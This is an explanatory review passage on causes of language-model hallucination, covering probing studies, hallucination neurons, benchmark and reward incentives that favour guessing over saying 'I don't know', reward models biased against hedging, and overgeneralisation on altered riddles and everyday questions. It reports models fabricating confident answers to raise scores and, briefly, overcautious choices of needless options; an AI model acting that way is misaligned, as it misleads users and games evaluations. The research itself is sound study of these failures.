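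### Answers that the model can almost produce

A model may invent an answer because the right one is missing, as the Karpathy example suggests, but it can also give a wrong answer when it contains evidence for the right one. Calderon and colleagues showed, without examining the models' internals, that large models had stored many facts that they failed to recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the same gap between storage and recall inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

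The models answered 500 trivia questions and got between 14% and 28% right. When a model did not rank the right answer's first token highest, the researchers checked whether they could read that token from the middle layers. They counted it as readable if it scored higher than up to eight alternatives of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. Their three reading methods found the right token in 23–42%, 33–43% and 27–31% of failures, depending on the model.

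For comparison, a random choice among nine candidates would be right 11% of the time, and a probe trained on randomly chosen answers scored 10–15%. Evidence for the right answer was therefore present in a substantial minority of failures, but it was often only strong enough to beat a few alternatives. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the failures.

Whether the model chooses the right token depends on its final margin over the strongest competitor:

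M = score of the correct token − score of the best alternative

Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the correct first token to a level typical of the model's successful answers. This made it the model's top choice in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. But the method required knowing the right answer, and it worked no better when the answer had been readable. The full answer was correct in only 31–38% of cases, because a correct first token can still lead to a wrong name.

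Stronger evidence comes from questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. They copied the activity entering the last quarter of the network from the successful run into the failing one, which produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying from a successful answer to a different question produced the right token in at most 12%. The model could therefore generate support for that fact, but a change in formatting could weaken it. This fits the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, where rewording a question brings out the right answer.

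Common words also have an advantage. The model's average state favoured the wrong token in 67–82% of failures, and this preference correlated with how often tokens appear in ordinary text. But removing the direction associated with frequency recovered only 2–5% of the right tokens, so frequency alone does not explain the failures.

Ruscio and Thompson's original code applied the network's final normalisation step twice, which distorted the results at the last layer. They have since revised the work and withdrawn their conclusion that different groups of models fail for different reasons.

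### Hallucination neurons

These complications would matter less if a small, fixed part of every model marked fabrication, because a monitor could watch that part. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, its individual computing units, can reliably predict hallucinations. The paper links these neurons to over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a request when the model should not, and finds that they already predict hallucinations in base models.

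The prediction works much less well when the subject changes. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on neurons from five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and software security. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on other subjects, which is only slightly better than chance.

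Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different neurons. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including mistakes about the sentiment of a financial sentence or whether code is vulnerable. Some of the drop may come from grouping invented facts with errors of judgement.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used three more similar sets of factual questions and found partial transfer. For each set, the classifiers selected 4 to 9 of the 348,160 neurons in the Gemma 3 4B model. The AUROC was 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for questions from web searches. Every classifier did better than chance on the other two sets, but no neuron appeared in all three selections.

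Of the 22 selected neurons that the researchers examined, 19 had activity closely correlated with that of neurons outside the selection. The method picks a few predictive neurons from a large group that carries much the same information, and slightly different data can lead it to pick others. Silencing nine of the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. The grading rules counted refusals as incorrect, so this small change doesn't show whether the model fabricated less. The neurons are useful for prediction within a subject, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that fabrication has a single source.

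### Does a model know what it does not know?

A model's internal activity can indicate that its answer may be wrong even when the answer doesn't reflect this. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier small Gemma chat model that predicted, before the model began its answer, whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. Yet when they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film or song, it leaned towards "Yes" even for names it had got every fact wrong about.

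A probe that predicts errors from a model's internal activity may be detecting only what the question is about, rather than any sign that the model is guessing. Obscure topics and recent dates tend to produce errors, and the model's activity reflects the question's content. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared probes with classifiers that saw only the question's wording, length, topic and similar information. On a new set of 784 questions, reading the activity of Qwen3-1.7B improved predictions of whether its answer would be correct by at most about 3 percentage points over these classifiers, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21–25 points on two established trivia sets. A model's activity can therefore carry information about correctness beyond what the question provides, but finding it in one model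 is little evidence that it exists in another.

Refusals can also depend on superficial cues. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of Kazei's questions. All 147 were about events after its training cutoff, and nearly every question of that kind named a year. The model declined none of the obscure older questions, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The winner was Rod Steiger.

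Kazei made this model begin every such wrong answer like a refusal by changing its activity once, but only about a third of the responses became actual refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the activity produced refusals at the same rate. Changing the activity in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. This direction in the model's activity seems to control how a response begins without changing what the model can recall.

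Such directions may not be specific to ignorance either. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) calculated separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests. For fictional things, one pair of questions was who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up novel. In Qwen3-4B, steering with any of the three directions also affected refusals of the other two kinds, so the directions share a component. Even if steering along one of them makes a model decline a question, that does not show that the model has represented a gap in its knowledge.

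*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for the stronger claim that a model monitors its own states. The model's reports must depend on internal information that an observer could not infer from the input, and it must represent something about its own representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold could detect tampering accurately without meeting the second condition.

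Singh and colleagues reexamined experiments that had seemed to show that models monitor their own internal activity. In one kind, models predicted labels derived from their own activity, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well or better. In the other, models had to detect when researchers had altered their activity, but four open models often reported tampering when the real cause was a suggestive prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for self-monitoring is insufficient, which leaves open whether some models can do it.

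A model's activity may contain information about whether a name is familiar, whether a question is answerable or whether its answer is likely to be right. Researchers can extract this information with probes, but that does not establish that the model uses it, that it concerns the model's own knowledge, or that strengthening it would prevent a fabrication. Interventions that keep activity within its normal range can help test whether the model uses the information, but so far the results have differed between Gemma and Llama.

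Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience suggests that the best current models can decline to answer far more reliably. That rate does not show whether the model has better internal signals or whether its training made it more likely to act on weak ones.

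## Why do models guess instead of saying they do not know?

A model may have some internal indication that it lacks a fact and still produce an answer. Most tests developers use to compare models reward this kind of guessing. Kalai and colleagues compare them to an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, where a student who doesn't know the answer can gain marks by guessing but not by leaving the question blank.

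### The arithmetic of guessing

Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". At least one of the possible answers must have some chance of being correct, so abstaining is never the best response.

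A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0, the expected score for answering is

expected score = p − L(1 − p)

For a model whose best answer is 40% likely to be right, the results are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score for answering | Confidence above which answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.4 | 75% |
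| 9 | −5.0 | 90% |

Answering beats abstaining when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set

penalty = t / (1 − t)

For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so a guess that is more likely right than wrong still raises the expected score.

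No single penalty suits every use, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question, as some human exams do. A rule that gives partial credit instead, with t points for abstaining and 0 for a mistake, creates the same incentive as the penalty.

### What popular benchmarks reward

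In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real software. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for reporting that it could not find the fault as for submitting a broken fix.

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

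The survey is small, and abstaining makes little sense on some of the tests, such as IFEval, which checks whether a model can follow instructions like avoiding commas. A newer test, AA-Omniscience, does penalise errors.

Two small OpenAI models show how much the grading rule can matter. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They first asked the questions alone, then added that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess:

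| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also makes more than three times as many errors. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking: GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 points and o4-mini −56.2. OpenAI's own earlier figures differ by a few points but show the same pattern.

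When told to guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. It answered about an additional 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. Without the instruction to guess, 43% of its answers were right. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly declined questions that it would have got wrong.

### Hidden and stated scoring rules

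Binary grading can also make a useful safeguard look harmful. To show this, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. Each model answered every question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it said "I don't know". This safeguard relies on the idea that invented answers tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's birthdays for Adam Kalai did.

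When the questions did not mention scoring, the consistency check had these effects (the error rates come from subtracting published scores, so they may be a point off):

| Model | Correct, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

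The check cut errors by about two thirds in three of the models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also discarded some correct answers, so accuracy fell in all four, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If scoring included a penalty of 1 for each error, the check would raise GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, and the developer would adopt it.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, offering credit for abstaining equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for a wrong answer. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the credit rose. Stating the rule alone improved some scores considerably. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score without the check from 0.02 to 0.22, and adding the check raised it to 0.26.

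However, the models answered far too often when errors were heavily penalized. Even though the question included the rule, all four had negative average scores without the check at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues report that the check improved every model's score at every stated penalty, including zero. But the method was different at zero penalty. The instructions told the models never to abstain, so the second step chose the better of the two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. This raised accuracy by one or two points. The result is therefore weaker support for consistency checks than it first appears, though it shows that a model can guess when asked to and abstain otherwise.

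Users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so tests with hidden scoring rules are closer to ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess...".

### From the scoreboard to the model

The scoring argument proves that guessing raises a score, but not that scoring makes models guess. A public benchmark does not normally change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They propose that evaluations act through selection, as developers compare training data, architectures and algorithms by their benchmark scores and keep what scores well.

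This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how strong the effect is. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, so a developer can choose to accept a lower score. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which sets its own training rewards and does not have to wait for the leaderboards to change.

Training provides a more direct link, because reinforcement learning often uses the same binary rule. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, and training then makes the rewarded answers more probable. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models this way on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable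 questions.

In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one. The solver has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The researchers deleted the words that said where the numbers start, which left too little information to solve the problem. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Standard training reduced refusals in all four models, in some cases by more than 80%. After it, Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 1% of the unanswerable questions in each of three test sets. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. This time Llama refused 70–79% of unanswerable questions, including factual ones such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model hardly improved on the unanswerable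 maths questions, refusing at most 4%. Most accuracy scores on solvable problems fell, by up to 10 points.

This is good evidence that rewards affect guessing, since the researchers changed only a tenth of the training problems. But a question that nobody can answer differs from one whose answer the model has not learned. *KARL* (2026) covers the second case, comparing several rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 19,200 ordinary factual questions. With a binary reward, the models became more accurate but stopped abstaining altogether. A three-level reward that treated abstentions differently from errors brought abstention back, but accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar subjects, including by 16.8% for Llama and 18.0% for Qwen on biomedical questions.

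Changing the reward may also not help if a model never abstains, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. The untreated models in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) refused 0% of the time, so the researchers had to create training examples by replacing the final answer in failed attempts with a refusal.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 312 papers and company reports in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*. They consider the claim that rewards favour answering supported but not settled. They still want a test that randomly assigns copies of one model to different rewards, keeps the data, training budget and evaluation the same, and repeats the process several times. *KARL* comes fairly close to this test for two small models.

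### Preferences for confident answers

Training on people's preferences can also make guessing more common. GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, which was an early warning but is weak evidence that the model fabricated more. A model that always said "I don't know" would also be badly calibrated, and GPT-4 had to choose one of the test's options, so the result does not show how often it would have abstained.

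An assistant can also learn to leave out phrases like "I think" from people's preferences between answers, without anyone asking it to sound certain. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict these preferences, then train the assistant to score well with it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained this way used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models did the opposite. The human ratings showed a bias against hedging, although people chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatic ones.

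Reward models can also favour stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that these models tended to prefer responses with a high confidence score attached, regardless of quality.

More recent reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark, with answers phrased as "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...". When the answer was wrong, all five scored the direct version higher. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy at picking the correct one fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained with such rewards would earn more reward for stating a wrong answer plainly than for admitting doubt about it.

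Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the direction for hedging from the reward models' internal activity. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. The models apparently already had the information needed to reward appropriate doubt, but a general bias against hedging had masked it. The same kind of correction did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which can encourage fabrication when the user's question contains a false assumption.

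These experiments tested the reward models, so they do not show how much an assistant trained with them would fabricate. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained assistants and found that optimising for a language-model judge's general approval increased fabrication in long answers, while a reward based on checking facts reduced it and led the models to abstain when uncertain.

### Does training for reasoning make it worse?

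Much of the training of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 uses problems with checkable answers and binary rewards. If these rewards encourage guessing, reasoning models might fabricate more. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared twelve models on three benchmarks and reports that those trained on whether their final answer was correct did fabricate more. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that do not exist, also found higher rates in reasoning models. They abstained more often when asked directly whether something existed, but did much worse on the other kinds of prompt.

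Comparisons between finished models can mislead, because developers usually change the data, the rewards and the training method together. Yu and colleagues describe one comparison of 12 pairs of models on two sets of factual questions. All four models fine-tuned on examples and then trained with reinforcement learning improved on both sets. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse on one set, TriviaQA. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that complete training pipelines can reduce fabrication and that partial ones tend to increase it. None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues checked on this question established that a specific change, with all else equal, had improved a model's reasoning while making it less factual.

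Reasoning length seems to matter little. *HalluWorld* (2026) varied it in two recent models. GPT-5.5 fabricated 4.8% of the time both with reasoning off and at the highest setting tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, mainly because its rate on questions about causes rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. But in *PhantomBench*, the open model GPT-OSS-20B fabricated less with medium reasoning than with low.

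*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on school maths problems made models more likely to invent the use of software tools, even though the training involved no tools. This looks like a habit of answering that has spread to other tasks. The training reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because the effect also appeared when the researchers prompted a model to reason without further training.

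OpenAI says that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons. Its two small reasoning models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, left 2.6% and 63.2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, respectively. Models trained to reason can therefore differ greatly in how often they guess, which probably depends more on the details of their training than on whether they reason.

### Where the guesses come from

The incentive argument does not explain why a model has false answers to offer. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology* that changing the rewards would not remove the underlying cause. In their view, a transformer guesses because it can only continue the text plausibly, with no mechanism for detecting that it has no answer or for withholding one. As evidence they cite their "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured collection of facts and blocks those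 that fail. It prevented every false answer in their experiments.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the false statements originate in pretraining, and use grading only to explain why later training does not remove them. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether better incentives can help.

The evidence is against Ackermann and Emanuilov on that point. A transformer can produce "I don't know" like any other sequence of tokens. GPT-5-mini produced such replies mostly when its answer would have been wrong, and Shi and colleagues made models refuse more without changing their architecture. The Licensing Oracle shows that an outside check can stop false answers on the subjects it covers, but it doesn't rule out other ways of reducing them. Whether models also need some connection to the world is a separate question.

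Even with better incentives, the threshold rule works only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline, but one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough. If it treats an answer as 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 40%, it will answer even when a wrong answer loses 3 points, and it will lose 1.4 points on average each time.

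## Why do models extend familiar patterns too far?

A model can also give a confident wrong answer because a question resembles one it has learned to answer. This is overgeneralisation, which means applying a learned pattern where it does not hold. Children do the same when they say "goed" instead of "went" because they have learned that English past tenses end in "-ed".

Any learner that generalises can extend a pattern too far, because its examples always fit more than one rule. Suppose that people in a model's training text walk to nearby places and drive to distant ones. The rule "walk if it is near" fits almost all of this text, but it fails when someone wants to wash their car at a nearby car wash.

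### Riddles with the trick removed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves on Friday after a three-day stay. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models and 100 people:

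| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

Most of the models' errors on altered riddles (90.8%) came from adding a trick that the question did not need.

The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model that had memorised a riddle was more likely to solve it and less likely to answer the altered version correctly, which is good evidence that the memorised answer interfered.

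The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded answers from the few participants who knew the riddles, so the rest had no memorized answer to misapply. Many of the altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests a trick. None of the models used extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly gave the literal answer when that was correct.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 149 variations on 25 classic logic puzzles. The leading models of the time solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variations. Such tests show that the failure exists, but their error rates can exaggerate how common it is when the puzzles are chosen because models fail them. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), for example, tested models on trivial versions of famous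 puzzles, and the people who wrote these versions were told to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer.

People make this kind of error too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday cause and effect, such as what happens to a table when a glass of water spills on it. Small changes in irrelevant details led both to make seemingly unpredictable mistakes.

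### Common tasks and likely answers

Most questions are not famous riddles, so a broader account has to explain errors on text the model has never seen. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that, because pretraining teaches a model to predict internet text, the model would be more accurate when the task is common, when the correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely. They expected this to hold even for tasks with a fixed procedure, where probability should not matter.

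One such task is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode, but it is more than 100 times rarer. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

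McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how likely that answer is as a piece of text. Only one message fits a cipher exactly, so a perfect estimate of the first term would be enough to identify it. A model's estimate is imperfect, so several candidates remain plausible. Suppose the correct but odd sentence seems to fit four times as well as a wrong but ordinary one. If the ordinary sentence is ten times as likely in general, it will still score 2.5 times as high overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

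GPT-4's accuracy varied as they predicted:

| What varied | Task | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, standard or rare version | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured such a preference more directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They asked small Gemma and Llama models which shift had produced a string of random letters. Nothing in a random string favours one shift over another, yet every model preferred some shifts to others. The preferences differed between models, so they probably do not just reflect how common each shift is online.

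### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated how distance affects the answer. They varied it from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models and calculated

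s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, with a flat curve. Instead, every model's score fell with distance along much the same curve as for coffee:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

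The shift δ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. A shift of −2.0 divides the odds of walking by about 7, so walking remains the more likely answer if the short distance has made it 100 times as likely as driving. The models therefore treated the purpose of the trip as one consideration among others. GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "drive", but its curve had the same shape. It only weakly favoured walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away.

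This means that a correct answer to the car wash question does not show that a model has taken the car into account. It may simply have learned that driving is the safe choice. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which one small edit removes the hidden requirement, for example by turning a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. The table gives the share of answers that chose the more demanding option, such as driving:

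| | When it was necessary | When it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

All ten models in the test chose the demanding option when it wasn't needed more often than they failed to choose it when it was. They can therefore overgeneralise in either direction, and an overcautious model will score well on a test that includes only trick questions. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which people largely agreed.

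The models still had trouble with questions like the original, where an object has to be at the destination. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

### Errors despite having the facts

A model that recommends walking to the car wash presumably has the information that the car must be there to be washed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested systematically for this gap between having a fact and using it. They paired scientists with similar biographies and wrote a description that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. The model had to name the scientist who matched the whole description. Two separate questions tested whether it could correctly state how the added fact applied to each scientist.

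Across 2,925 questions, the results were:

| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning | Share of errors made despite knowing both facts (less / more reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% / 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78% / 80% |

A lucky guess on the two extra questions would count as knowledge, so the figures in the last column may be somewhat too high. But when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst made 3.4%. The models could compare the scientists when given the facts, but had trouble recalling the right fact while making the comparison. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have given it an advantage.

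Hu and colleagues explain the errors as a competition between a common association and the fact that should decide the question. For example, text about special relativity nearly always mentions Einstein, so a model may choose him even if the description says that the physicist did not formulate the theory. In their mathematical model, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities is roughly

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ π(shortcut) / π(correct)

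where π is how often each association appears in the training text, provided that the shortcut supports its answer at least as strongly as the correct association does. But the derivation also assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

The simplest version of this idea, that models favour whatever is most frequent, also failed a test. Every model made fewer errors, not more, when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a more specific association, such as between a person and an award, but they could not measure how often these associations appeared in the training text.

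They also wrote 500 everyday questions in the style of the car wash problem. In one, a mechanic is waiting to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the question is whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

A model may point out a problem and still carry on. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on physically impossible tasks full of distracting numbers. When GLM-5.1 recognised that a task was impossible, it still went along with it 86.2% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, but the researchers had selected questions that made a model fail.

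### Which effects have faded?

Models without extended reasoning have trouble setting aside what they have learned about the world. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) found that accuracy on logic problems was 14 percentage points lower, on average, when the statements contradicted common knowledge. Adding steps to the problems changed the gap only slightly, so complexity was not the main cause.

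Simple changes to familiar rules now cause reasoning models little trouble. In *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), models read the commentary on a soccer shootout with five shots per team and named the winner. The rules varied in ways that did not make the counting any harder. In one version a team scored by missing the net, and in another the lowest score won.

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and an Nvidia version of Llama, got every question right under all seven sets of rules. Five low-priced models without extended reasoning averaged 98.8% under the normal rules and 95.6% when misses counted as scores. Seven higher-priced ones, several of them quite old, fell from 93.7% to 84.6%.

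Adding three worked examples to the prompt seemed to lower accuracy. The reasoning models' accuracy fell to 91% when misses scored, and Gemma 2 27B's fell from 48% to 7%. However, the researchers had drawn these prompts from the half of the questions that were hardest for models, so the examples may not have caused the drop. Albright and colleagues also note that models were less certain when they were wrong, so some errors may have been chance mistakes rather than a return to the normal rules.

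The effect of task rarity has also faded, though not completely. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, some of the tests they had used on earlier models. It was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9%) as from the first letters (100%). The gap between common and rare tasks returned when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

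The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. The same model decoded 92% of cipher messages when the answer was a very likely sentence and 47% when it was a very unlikely one. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

More reasoning does not remove every form of the problem. It helped DeepSeek and Claude considerably with the scientists, but it barely helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini. The models that chose driving unnecessarily in Li and colleagues' paired questions used their default reasoning settings. None of these studies tested the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown how much of the problem remains in them.

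### Invented words and reversed facts

Models can overgeneralise without using anything like a rule. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-J, an open model with public training data, to turn made-up adjectives into nouns by choosing between "-ness" and "-ity", as in "friquishness" from "friquish" and "cormasivity" from "cormasive".

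Two older models of human language learning, one that applies rules and one that works by analogy with stored words, could both explain GPT-J's choices for word endings such as "-ish", which nearly always take the same suffix. Where the suffix varies in English, the analogy model explained GPT-J's choices better. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often each real word appeared in its training text. People seem to rely more on how many different words follow a pattern and less on how often they have met each one.

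An invented adjective has no established noun, so neither choice is strictly an error. But the same process would produce errors if a rare word was an exception to a pattern that similar, more common words all followed.

Models can also generalise too little. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

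Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that the reversed fact is sometimes present. The association seems easier to follow in the direction the text usually presents it.

### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied how chatbots overgeneralise findings when they summarise papers. For example, if a study reports that a treatment was effective in a particular group of patients, a summary that says the treatment "is effective" extends the finding to everyone, although each word may look faithful to the source.

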